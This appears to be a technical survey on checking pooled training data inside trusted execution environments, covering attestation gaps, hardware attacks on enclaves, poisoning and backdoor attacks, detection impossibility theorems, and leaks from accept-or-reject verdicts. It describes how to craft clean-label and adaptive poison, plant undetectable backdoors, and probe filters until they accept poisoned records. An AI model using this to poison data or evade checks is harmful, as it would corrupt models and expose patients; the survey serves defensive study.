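# Checking and cleaning pooled training data inside trusted execution environments when no party may see it

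## How data can be checked when nobody may look at it

Hospitals, banks and other organisations could often train a better machine-learning model by pooling their records, but privacy law or commercial interest keeps them from showing those records to one another. They can pool the data inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a hardware-protected area of a processor or GPU whose contents the machine's owner and operator cannot read or alter. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX enclaves each protect a whole virtual machine, Nvidia builds GPUs that can join them, and the large cloud companies rent out this hardware. Secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols for computing a joint result on private inputs, needs no special hardware but requires far more computation.

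Quality control is harder when data is pooled in an enclave, because nobody may open the files, notice an odd column and ask about it. Every test has to run as code that the parties agreed on beforehand, and it may release only a small answer. Such a test is a blind check, and its answer, usually accept or reject, is the verdict. The acceptance criteria are the tests and thresholds that a dataset must pass before training.

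Suppose five hospitals want to train a model that detects pneumonia. Each contributes 40,000 patient records, and each record holds a chest X-ray, a few fields such as age, height and weight, and a label for whether the patient had pneumonia. One of the hospitals may be careless or hostile, but the others do not know whether any is, or which one. That hospital's records would make up a fifth of the 200,000 used for training.

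### From the hospital to the verdict

The details differ between systems, but the path of a hospital's data is roughly this:

1. The hospital encrypts its records with a key of its own and uploads the result to ordinary cloud storage, which nobody has to trust. The encrypted dataset is a sealed contribution.
2. One of the parties, or a service provider, starts an enclave with the agreed code in it. As the software loads, each layer computes a cryptographic hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the code changes. The enclave also generates a fresh pair of keys, and the private one never leaves its memory.
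3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the enclave's public key. This is attestation. The hospital checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that the report is fresh, and that the hashes match the code it agreed to.
4. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its data key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it over.
5. The enclave decrypts the records, runs the checks and releases the verdict. If the verdict is "accept", training can begin.

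The comparison in step 3 depends on the hospital knowing what the hashes should be. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, therefore require that anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical copy with the same hash. Otherwise, a hospital learns that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. They used the procedure to test a Google model on another organisation's private questions without either side seeing the other's material.

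Key release can also go through an intermediary. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise et al., 2024) describes Citadel++, a joint-training system in which the data owners give their keys to a key-distribution service that itself runs in an enclave. The service attests the training enclaves, checks the session's configuration against the agreed one, hands over the keys and then discards them. Anyone who wants to run a second session on the same data must then go back to the owners.

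The result of a check must also be tied to the data that was checked, or a hospital could submit a clean dataset for checking and a different one for training. Akkus, Rimac and Chen (2024), in *PraaS*, a system that produces verifiable statements about hidden datasets, have the enclave sign its answer together with a hash of the dataset it examined. Anyone who holds the attestation report can then confirm that a genuine chip ran this program on this dataset and got this answer, even after the enclave has shut down. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, use a similar method for training in which the data stay at each site. Every participant commits to a hash of its dataset before training starts, and the enclave compares each block it reads with that commitment. This stops a participant from changing its data later in response to how training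 is going, but they note that it does not "prevent clients from providing bad data".

### What attestation proves

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A program with a flaw or a backdoor would also produce a valid attestation report, so someone has to read the program first.

The second gap for the five hospitals concerns the data. A valid report can show that all 40,000 of a hospital's records were checked for plausible ages. It gives no evidence that the patients exist, that the labels are right or that the records won't harm the model. If a hospital invents 40,000 patients with plausible ages, the enclave will correctly compute "accept" and sign it.

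Even establishing which code ran takes some work. Chen and colleagues note that the report for a protected virtual machine typically covers only its initial memory, meaning the firmware that loads everything else. It leaves out the operating system's kernel and files, which load later, and the machine's owner can normally log in and install software without changing the report. To fix this, Chen and colleagues put hashes of the kernel into the measured firmware, check the application's files against known hashes as the machine reads them, and remove remote login. A hospital told that a service is "attested" should ask how much of the software the hashes cover.

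### The trust that remains

An enclave moves trust from the cloud company's staff and software to the chip. Asad and colleagues explain that, with AMD's chips, a user still has to trust the manufacturer to have built the silicon honestly, kept its root keys safe and written firmware without exploitable holes. The user also has to trust whoever houses the running machine not to tamper with it. That is usually the cloud company, so the user relies on it to protect the hardware even though the design assumes its software may be hostile.

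Recent attacks cast doubt on both assumptions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used a memory probe that cost under $1,000 to extract the key behind Intel's attestation, which made it possible to sign reports for software running outside any enclave. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forged Intel TDX reports with $159 of parts that an intruder can fit in minutes. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing and leftover cache contents, don't require a visit to the server. *SKYFALL* used one to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine running under SEV-SNP.

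The attack in *Mior* (2026) also works through software. It lets a host read and change a protected machine's memory, or give a malicious machine the attestation report of a harmless one. The attacker must control the BIOS, the program that manages the virtual machines, and a device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and AMD plans to send server makers platform firmware to counter it in December 2026. The connection to the enclave can also be insecure. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a compromised one.

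How much the physical attacks matter depends on where the machine is. In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel excluded them from what it promises its enclaves will resist, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) reasonably argues that it is hard to install a probe in a guarded data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that technicians, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion can all provide access. This gives the five hospitals a reason not to put the server in one of their basements, since the hostile hospital, if there is one, might then be the host. It could forge a report, collect the other four hospitals' keys and read their records.

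Chen and colleagues set such attacks aside and assume that the enclave's guarantees hold. This seems a fair simplification for a study of bad data, because a hospital can poison the pool without breaking the hardware, simply by contributing bad data that is properly encrypted and sent with a valid key.

### Honest faults and poison

Most bad data is accidental. One hospital records height in inches while the others use centimetres. Another moves to a new records system and exports 3,000 patients twice. A third takes its labels from billing codes instead of the radiologist's reading, and some of the labels are wrong. Skew is harder to call an error. If nearly all of a hospital's pneumonia cases come from intensive care, where staff use a portable X-ray machine, the model may learn to recognise the machine. Checking records one at a time cannot detect this skew, because each record is correct.

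Poison means training records that somebody planted to change the trained model's behaviour. The crudest version is to relabel pneumonia scans as healthy to make the model worse. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes an early enclave system for joint training that allowed for both malicious and negligent participants. Malice and negligence call for different evidence. A test that caught unit errors last year will probably catch them next year, because such errors don't adapt to the test, but someone who plants poison can study the test and design records to pass it.

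A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The hostile hospital might put a small bright square in the corner of 400 pneumonia scans and label them healthy. The trained model would then classify ordinary scans well but label any scan with the square as healthy. Those 400 scans are one per cent of the hospital's contribution and 0.2 per cent of the pool, so average accuracy would barely change.

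In that example, a radiologist who opened the scans would see that the labels are wrong. This check would not catch clean-label poison, because its labels look correct to a human reader. The hospital could put the square only on scans of patients who really are healthy, and blur those scans slightly so that the square is easier for the model to learn than the lungs.

A filter scores individual records and removes the suspicious ones. Adaptive poison is poisoned data designed by someone who knows how the filter works. If the hospital knows that the filter discards scans that differ too much from the average healthy scan, it can adjust its poisoned scans until they are close to that average.

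This last case is more likely when data is pooled in an enclave, because the hospitals are supposed to read the agreed code, including its thresholds, before they release their keys, and the hostile hospital reads it too. The commitment that Guo and colleagues describe does not help, since the attacker has finished adapting before it commits. The parties could keep the filter secret. Citadel++ runs a model owner's unseen training code in a sandbox that lets information out only through the system's privacy controls, and a filter could perhaps run the same way. But then the honest hospitals could not read the tests applied to their data either.

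### What blindness removes and what it leaves

Nobody outside the enclave can see the records, but code inside it reads them all unencrypted and can process them as it could on an ordinary server. It can delete exact duplicates, and it can multiply any adult height below 90 by 2.54, assuming the height was entered in inches. It can also compare the hospitals' datasets, for instance to find a patient who appears in two of the five, which no hospital could do alone. Each hospital can still look at its own records before sealing them, so a careless hospital that is willing to clean its data can do so.

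Inside an enclave, no person can follow up on a check by inspecting the records it flags. Suppose a check finds 600 scans from one hospital that are labeled "pneumonia" but that a trial model confidently classifies as healthy. In an open project, a radiologist would look at twenty of them. If the labels were wrong, the radiologist would correct them. If the scans showed an unusual but genuine form of the disease, they would be some of the most useful records in the pool. If all twenty had the same odd mark in the corner, the other hospitals would raise it with the hospital that sent them. Inside the enclave, all three cases can produce the same count of 600, and the code has to apply a response that the hospitals chose before any of them knew the count.

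Thresholds have the same problem. Akkus and colleagues, for example, suggest checking that age in a health dataset is a positive number below 100. Anyone who looked at the rejected records would notice patients who really were 100 or older and raise the limit. If the enclave reports only acceptance or rejection, those patients' records are dropped, or the whole contribution is rejected because of them, and nobody finds out why. The designers can have the enclave release more detail, such as a count of failures for each rule, but every extra number reveals something about the records.

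No one can read a record and use their judgement to relabel it. Code can drop a suspicious label or replace it with a model's prediction, but replacing it means trusting the model over the hospital that treated the patient.

### The Citadel++ claim

Some designers of enclave systems regard the problem as largely solved. In designing Citadel++, Chen and colleagues assume that an enclave can efficiently check whether a dataset is trustworthy and useful while keeping the data confidential. They write that such checks ensure that data owners supply what they agreed to. They take this as given and focus the rest of their design on keeping the data secret.

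The Citadel++ paper supports the statement with a single reference, to the PraaS paper, whose three authors also co-wrote Citadel++. PraaS provides weaker support than the statement suggests. In it, Akkus and colleagues propose checking format, internal consistency (a body-mass index should agree with height and weight) and anything else a data user programs. The functions they built draw random samples, look for repeated items, compute statistics and count records. They did not test whether any of these detects poisoned data, or whether a dataset that passes improves a model.

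The claim could still be right. Any test that a computer can run on open data can in principle run in an enclave, so a good test for trustworthiness, if one exists, could run there while the data stays confidential. The PraaS experiments do not address whether such a test exists or whether it would still work when nobody can follow up on its results.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how data can be checked when nobody may look at it. Mathematical proofs can establish that, under certain assumptions, no check of a given type will catch certain poisons. Measurements of prototypes show how long a check on sealed data takes and what it costs, but not whether it catches anything. Researchers test that in controlled experiments by planting known faults or poison and counting what a method finds. The same code flags the same records in an enclave, so these results carry over unless the researchers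 chose their thresholds by looking at the data or the answers. The documentation of commercial platforms establishes which checks a customer can run today. Case reports and the rules of data-sharing consortia record what organisations have demanded of one another, but they omit faults that nobody noticed.

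## Mathematical limits on detecting bad data

Whether a good test for poisoned data exists is partly a mathematical question. Most of the proofs assume a detector that can read every record, and some also assume that it has exact knowledge of what clean data look like. A blind check has no advantage over such a detector, so the same limits apply to it.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

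*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a detector cannot tell a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. It gives two examples from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs, and a model trained on the result became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet each altered photograph still shows a cat and is correctly labelled, and some real cat photographs include hats. In the second, they changed no training data. Because of what ImageNet's own "tennis ball" photographs contain, pasting a tennis ball into another picture is enough to make a model answer "tennis ball". By most definitions, an unplanted trigger like this counts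 as a backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports more such triggers in models trained on unpoisoned data.

The same thing could happen in the five hospitals' pool. One hospital's portable X-ray machine might print a small bright mark in the corner of each scan, and most of its patients might have the same diagnosis. A hostile hospital could deliberately produce identical pixels and labels by painting the same mark on scans with that diagnosis.

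Some statistical methods remove planted records with a guarantee, but they rely on knowing the shape of the clean data, for instance that they roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues find that each existing defence depends on an assumption. Some rely on poison standing apart in a model's internal representations, others on the trigger being small or on poisoned records making the model worse on clean ones. An attacker who adapts the poison can violate any of these assumptions.

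They add the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure a feature's strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data and record how well the models classify examples that contain the feature. Let g(k) be the average result when the training subset contains exactly k such examples. The feature's strength at k is g(k+1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. They assume that when k is a fixed fraction of the number of poisoned records, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other equally common feature by some margin. This is sensible because a working backdoor must raise g from a low value to a high one, so g must climb steeply somewhere.

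They also assume that a linear formula can predict a model's output from the list of records used to train it. They prove that if the margin is large compared with the formula's error, the poisoned records are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. The proof assumes that the defender knows how many records are poisoned, so in practice they try several possible counts. They also search for approximate solutions, because the problem is too slow to solve exactly.

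They tested the assumption against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, training 100,000 models for each attack. It held in seven. In the eighth, which poisoned 5 per cent of the images, their measure of how well strength picks out the poison was only 60.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more had no effect. With subsets of 30 per cent instead of 50, the figure rose to 99.3. They found the cause by examining the images they knew to be poisoned, which the hospitals could not have done.

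### A theorem about universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on detecting backdoored training data. In their set-up, an attacker may replace a share of the training records with backdoored ones, and the detector tests whether this happened. The detector has access to the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean records, but not to the attacker's distribution. If there are infinitely many possible records, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than random guessing.

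If there are finitely many possible records, say K, a detector needs at least about √(βK ln(1/(2α))) training records, where α is the error rate the parties will tolerate and β measures how much the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. Suppose a hospital record held only age, height, weight and diagnosis, with 100, 100, 150 and 2 possible values. There would be three million possible records, and for β = 0.1 and α = 0.05 the minimum would be about 830. The pool of 200,000 is well above that, so the bound doesn't rule out detection, but it doesn't prove that detection is possible either. For a greyscale X-ray of just 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, the minimum has more than 4,900 digits.

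This theorem covers only universal detectors, which must work against any backdoor. A detector built for a particular kind of trigger can still succeed, and Pichler and colleagues accept that some do. They also observe that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models. A hospital choosing among those defences would not know how often each one raises a false alarm.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar theorem for data recorded from physical systems. Any detector that passes some clean dataset also passes some poisoned one, even when the maximum number of corrupted channels is known. If the same holds for pooled records, the five hospitals would gain little from assuming that at most one of them is hostile.

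Some learning problems are not open to backdoors. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that this depends on memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of unrelated groups of inputs to which a type of model can attach arbitrary labels without changing its answers on ordinary data. The attack is impossible when this capacity is zero, and *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once.

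Models often have spare capacity. If ordinary records vary along only a few of the dimensions that a linear classifier can use, an attacker can put the trigger in an unused one. When there are enough unused dimensions, a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like. The attacker can succeed with a number of poisoned records that depends on the model's complexity and not on the size of the pool, so these records can be a tiny share of a large pool. A rule that accepts any contribution with less than 1 per cent suspicious records therefore gives little protection by itself.

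Under certain assumptions, the hospitals would face nearly the same problem if they skipped detection and used a training method that tolerates poison. Manoj and Blum prove that, under those assumptions, a method that reliably learns a backdoor-free model can also be used to find the poisoned records.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

The strongest impossibility results concern a different attacker, the party that trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor.

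In the first, the trainer adds a component that checks digital signatures to the finished model. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, and only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. A client who can only query the model will not find an input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A client who reads the model's code might still notice the extra component.

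The second method defeats that inspection too. The trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. For a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, no efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, the same kind of assumption that post-quantum cryptography relies on. A version for another simple network assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of noisy data.

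A hospital that only contributes data can use neither method, because it doesn't control the model's code or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The danger in an enclave comes from whoever writes the training program or supplies its random seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client provide the randomness, or that several servers generate it jointly. An enclave running agreed code could also generate its own random numbers, which would block the second method as long as the hardware works and someone has read the code.

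Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a contributor cannot get the same cryptographic protection by poisoning labels. If poisoned examples can teach a model the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule through the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

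The result is more useful after an incident than when the hospitals decide whether to accept a dataset. It concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs a sample of inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers, but the hospitals don't know which of their 200,000 scans are triggers. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned images themselves against a secret rule.

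### Limiting the damage

A filter that misses some poison may still be good enough if the remaining poison does little harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate an upper limit on the harm for a defender who removes outliers and then trains on what is left. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds r poisoned records for every clean one. The filter keeps only records inside a permitted region, for instance those close enough to the average record with the same label. For any candidate model θ, define

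U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean records + r × largest loss of θ on any record in the permitted region.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model gets a record wrong. The second term covers the worst the attacker can do to θ, which is to submit copies of the single most damaging record that the filter lets through. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that total can't be higher than U(θ) for any θ. The clean records' part of the loss can't be higher than the total. The smallest value of U is therefore a limit on the damage, provided that four conditions hold:

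- The loss is convex, meaning that training has no false minima to get stuck in. This excludes ordinary neural networks, though a linear classifier trained on features from a fixed network qualifies.
- There are enough data for the loss on clean training records to be close to the loss on new ones.
- The filter removes few clean records that matter to the model.
- The poison cannot influence the permitted region. For a filter based on distance from the average, the defender has to know the true averages of the clean classes.

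The last condition is the hardest to meet in a sealed pool. Steinhardt and colleagues ran their attacks against two filters, one that used the true averages and one that computed averages from the poisoned data. They used handwritten digits (ones against sevens), photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB film reviews.

| Data | Source of the averages | Poison added | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
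| Digits | Clean data | 30% | At most 4% (certified limit 7%) |
| Dogs and fish | Clean data | 30% | At most 4% (certified limit 10%) |
| Film reviews | Clean data | 3% | 23%, up from 12% |
| Digits | Poisoned data | 30% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | Poisoned data | 30% | 22% |

The filter does so much worse with poisoned averages because the poison pulls the averages towards itself. The permitted region moves with them, so records that the original filter would have discarded now pass. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with at most 5 per cent poison. But a hospital that sends only poison adds 40,000 records to 160,000 clean ones, which is 25 per cent of the clean total.

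The hospitals could take the averages from a source that no contributor controls, such as a curated public collection of X-rays. The patients in that collection would have to resemble the hospitals' own, or the filter would throw out genuine cases and break the third condition. Calculating the limit also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters on known datasets at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a running system.

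Their limit also applies only to average loss. The bright-square backdoor leaves that average almost unchanged, so a pool could meet a strict limit and still contain it. Some certificates do cover backdoors, such as those from methods that train separate models on separate portions of the data and combine their answers, but Khaddaj and colleagues note that these tolerate only a small number of poisoned records before accuracy suffers. Even for simple models, exact robustness can be impractical to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who change labels so that the model misclassifies one chosen case. It proves that computing a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all inputs, but upper and lower bounds could be computed efficiently for many public datasets.

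### What a trusted party adds

Pooling data can also fail when every party is honest. If two hospitals label by conflicting rules, no single model will fit both. *Should We Combine Our Data?* (Haghifam, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines how precisely two parties can test for such conflicts before they share anything.

Suppose hospitals A and B hold n labelled records each and agree on a class of classifiers, H. Let opt be the smallest number of mistakes that any classifier in H makes on the combined data. A test must output "match" with probability at least 0.9 if opt is 0, and "far" with probability at least 0.9 if opt is t or more. Either output is acceptable when opt is between 0 and t, so a smaller t means a sharper test. The test must also satisfy ε-differential privacy, meaning that replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller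 ε gives more privacy.

The task is easy for a trusted curator, who sees both datasets and publishes only a result. Replacing one record changes opt by at most 1, so the curator can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and publish the sum. Haghifam and colleagues state that this achieves a t of order 1/ε, and the constant is simple to work out. Put the cut-off at t/2. Laplace noise of this scale exceeds a positive number z with probability ½e^(−εz). If opt is 0, the answer is wrong only when the noise exceeds t/2. If opt is t, it is wrong only when the noise falls below −t/2, which is equally likely. For 90 per cent reliability on both sides,

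½e^(−εt/2) ≤ 0.1, so t ≥ 2 ln(5)/ε ≈ 3.2/ε.

At ε = 0.1, the curator can distinguish a perfect fit from one with 33 mistakes, whether the hospitals hold a thousand records or a million. This applies to a single answer, and repeated answers use up more of the privacy budget.

Without a curator, the hospitals have to exchange messages, and everything each one sees must protect the other's records. Haghifam and colleagues derive a lower bound on t for halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide the space of records with a flat boundary. They show that t can be forced up to at least a constant times d log(m/d)/ε, where d is the number of numerical features in a record and m is the number of different feature combinations a record can have. For d = 100 and m = 1,000,000, d log(m/d) is about 920, compared with 3.2 for the curator, though the paper doesn't give the constant.

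This bound holds for some sets of possible records, but not all. It also requires d to be large enough, m to be at least a constant times d, ε to be small, and n to be at least of order md log(m/d)/ε, which is above 900 million in this example. A weaker bound covers smaller datasets. With 40,000 records per hospital and ε = 0.1, it is about 55/ε, again times an unknown constant. The best general protocol in the paper needs a t of order d² log(m) (d + log log m)/ε, so the true requirement could be much higher than the lower bound.

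The increase in t comes from the messages. Haghifam and colleagues construct datasets for which the test's answer also solves a second problem, which two parties can solve only by revealing about d log(m/d) bits to each other. Differential privacy limits what the messages can reveal about any one record, so the parties can convey enough information only if many records depend on the secret, which requires a larger t.

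An enclave could plausibly act as the curator, since it can read both datasets, add the noise internally and release one answer. This is an inference, because Haghifam and colleagues do not study enclaves, and it depends on the hardware keeping the data secret. They point out that secure computation, the family of methods that includes MPC, can also replace the curator and reach a t of order 1/ε under cryptographic assumptions. The larger t applies only to parties who want privacy even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An enclave's advantage over MPC would therefore be speed rather than a sharper test.

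The test would need some adjustment for real scans. If 1 per cent of the labels in 80,000 records are wrong, the best classifier might make 800 mistakes even though both hospitals are honest. A curator could move the cut-off, because the same noise separates 800 mistakes from 833 just as well as 0 from 33, but the hospitals would first have to agree on the baseline of 800. For a neural network, nobody can compute opt exactly in practice. The check would have to count a trained model's mistakes instead, and replacing one record could change that count by more than 1, so the noise calculation would no longer hold.

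A "match" also doesn't show whether the data contains a backdoor. In Manoj and Blum's definition, an attack requires a classifier in H that fits both the clean and the poisoned records without mistakes, so opt is 0 and the test would report a match.

### Worst cases and real poison

These impossibility results are about the worst case. The theorem by Pichler and colleagues doesn't estimate how many attackers would find the backdoor that defeats a given detector, or show whether that backdoor would do what the attacker wants. The lower bound for halfspaces relies on specially constructed sets of records, which clinical data may not resemble.

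The answer probably also varies a lot between datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weak result on film reviews to the reviews' many irrelevant features, which give an attacker more freedom than the images did. X-rays might behave like either, and a proof can't show which. It also can't show how often real poison comes close to the worst case. Measuring that would take a record of actual attacks, or experiments in which people who know the filter try to get past it.

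## What an accept-or-reject answer gives away

A contributor who doesn't know how the filter works can still get past it by submitting different inputs and seeing which are accepted. Each verdict gives the contributor one bit of information, so ten verdicts on well-chosen inputs can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish about a million.

Two kinds of participant might abuse an accept-or-reject answer. A poisoner can resubmit a dataset with small changes until the enclave accepts it. A curious participant can choose tests whose results reveal something about another hospital's records. A remedy for one abuse often does nothing to prevent the other.

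### Recovering a number from chosen tests

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) runs statistical tests on hidden datasets using cryptography instead of enclaves. The paper gives an example from a drug study, in which an organisation with no right to know the drug's mean efficacy requests a test of whether the mean is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes. If the mean is 0.9, the ninetieth test reveals it.

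That search is slow because each rejection rules out a single value. A one-sided test, such as "accept if the mean is at most 50", rules out half the remaining range. Suppose the secret is the mean age of a hospital's patients, which must lie between 0 and 100. If the enclave accepts at 50, the next test uses 25. If it rejects that, the next uses 37.5. The number of verdicts needed is

log₂(starting range / precision), rounded up.

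Halving the range with each verdict finds the mean to a precision of 0.1 in log₂(1,000), or about ten, verdicts. Raising the guess in steps of 0.1 could take a thousand. A hospital may not care who knows its patients' mean age, but a bank would care a good deal who knows its default rate.

An attacker can also learn about a single patient by differencing, which means comparing the verdicts on two datasets that differ by one record. Suppose the attacker has already worked out that a hospital's data contain exactly 3,120 pneumonia cases, so the test "at least 3,120 cases" passes. One patient then withdraws consent, and the hospital removes that patient's record. If the same test now fails, the patient had pneumonia.

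Finding the patient's age takes a little more work. With 40,000 records and ages in whole years up to 100, the ages add up to a whole number between 0 and 4,000,000, which 22 verdicts can determine exactly. After the withdrawal, the total drops by between 0 and 100, and seven more verdicts show by how much. An attacker who can write tests freely doesn't have to wait for a withdrawal, because one test can cover all records and the next can leave out "women aged 83 and 171 centimetres tall".

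### Leaks from the filter itself

Data can also leak when nobody chooses the tests. Many filters compare records with one another, so whether one record survives can depend on whether another is present. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues exploit this dependence in a routine cleaning step, the removal of duplicates.

An attacker who wants to know whether a particular image is in the training data plants a copy of it with a wrong label. Suppose the filter deletes both copies whenever it finds a pair. The mislabelled copy then survives only if the original was absent. After training, the attacker queries the model on that image. If the model shows no sign of having learned the wrong label, the original was probably there.

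They tested this on 250 CIFAR-10 images, training on a random half of the collection plus the planted copies. The last column below gives the share of present images the attacker identified while wrongly naming only 1 in 10,000 absent ones.

| What the filter does | What the attacker plants | Present images identified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Eight mislabelled copies (best earlier attack) | 6.3% |
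| Deletes both copies | Nothing (standard attack) | 2.7% |
| Deletes both copies | One mislabelled copy | 98.0% |
| Keeps one exact copy | One mislabelled copy | 40.9% |
| Keeps one of several near-copies | Eight near-copies | 90.4% |

The eight near-copies in the last row are each similar enough to the original to count as its duplicate, but not similar enough to count as duplicates of each other. Most of them survive if the original is absent, and about one survives if it is present. This attack depends on the filter's similarity threshold, which the attacker in these tests knew. Debenedetti and colleagues find that the attack still works if the attacker has to guess the threshold and is off by 2 per cent in either direction, so randomising it slightly wouldn't help. If a developer reuses the same settings, an attacker can also learn the threshold in one round and use it in the next.

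Filters against poisoned data can leak in the same way. FoolsGold, a defence for training in which the data stay at each site, reduces the influence of participants whose model updates look too similar, because they may be colluding. Debenedetti and colleagues added an attacker whose photographs resembled those of a target participant. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold suppressed both, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photographs. The attacker could therefore tell whether the target was taking part, with 85 per cent accuracy over ten runs, against 67.5 per cent for a strong attacker who didn't use the filter. The experiment was small, with five ordinary participants holding 90 photographs each.

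The five hospitals would probably want to remove patients who appear twice. A hostile hospital that once treated a patient could plant that patient's scan with the wrong label and learn from the finished model whether one of the others had treated the patient too. If the enclave reported the number of duplicates it found, the hostile hospital could learn this without the model. Training with differential privacy doesn't prevent the leak, because removing duplicates beforehand invalidates the guarantee, as Debenedetti and colleagues show. They still recommend removing duplicates, since models memorise repeated records far more readily.

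*Curation Leaks* (2026) studies a related arrangement, in which a private dataset guides the selection of training records from a public pool. It describes attacks meant to infer who is in the private dataset from the selection scores, the list of selected public records, or the final model. The list is the closest of these to a set of accept-or-reject answers.

### Resubmitting until the gate accepts

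The theory of how many attempts a poisoner needs comes from work on spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider a spammer who can send any message through a filter and see whether it passes. The spammer only needs to find a passing message close to the intended one, not reconstruct the filter. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, they show the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the number of features. Other rules are much harder to probe. If a filter accepts exactly two messages and the spammer knows the less useful one, finding the other takes luck or an exhaustive search.

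Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extend this to filters for which either the rejected records or the accepted ones form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. When the rejected region is convex, the search works like this:

1. The attacker starts from the record it would like to plant, which the filter rejects, and picks a distance.
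2. It changes one feature at a time by that distance, up and then down. With D features this makes 2D attempts.
3. If the filter rejects them all, convexity implies that it also rejects everything closer, where distance means the total change over all features. If it accepts one, the attacker has a record that works and looks for a closer one.
4. The attacker narrows the gap between the two distances and repeats.

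A refined version needs on the order of L + √L·D attempts, where L is the number of times the attacker must narrow the gap. In the worst case, any method needs at least the larger of L and D. If the first accepted record is at most 100 times the minimum distance away, and the attacker will accept a distance 10 per cent above that minimum, L is 6. The formula gives about 16 attempts for a record with four numerical fields (D = 4) and about 10,000 for a 64-by-64 X-ray (D = 4,096), both up to a constant factor.

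A filter that keeps records close to the average, like the one Steinhardt and colleagues analysed, has a convex *accepted* region. In this case, Nelson and colleagues' method needs roughly D⁵ attempts, or about 1,000 for four fields and 10¹⁸ for the X-ray. That is an upper limit for one method, so an attacker might need fewer.

An attacker can also learn about a single record from a gate that accepts or rejects whole datasets, even when the dataset has 40,000 records. Suppose the gate rejects any contribution with more than 400 suspicious records. The attacker builds a dataset with exactly 400 records that it knows to be suspicious, then replaces one of the ordinary records with the record it wants to test. The gate will reject the dataset only if it counts that record as suspicious.

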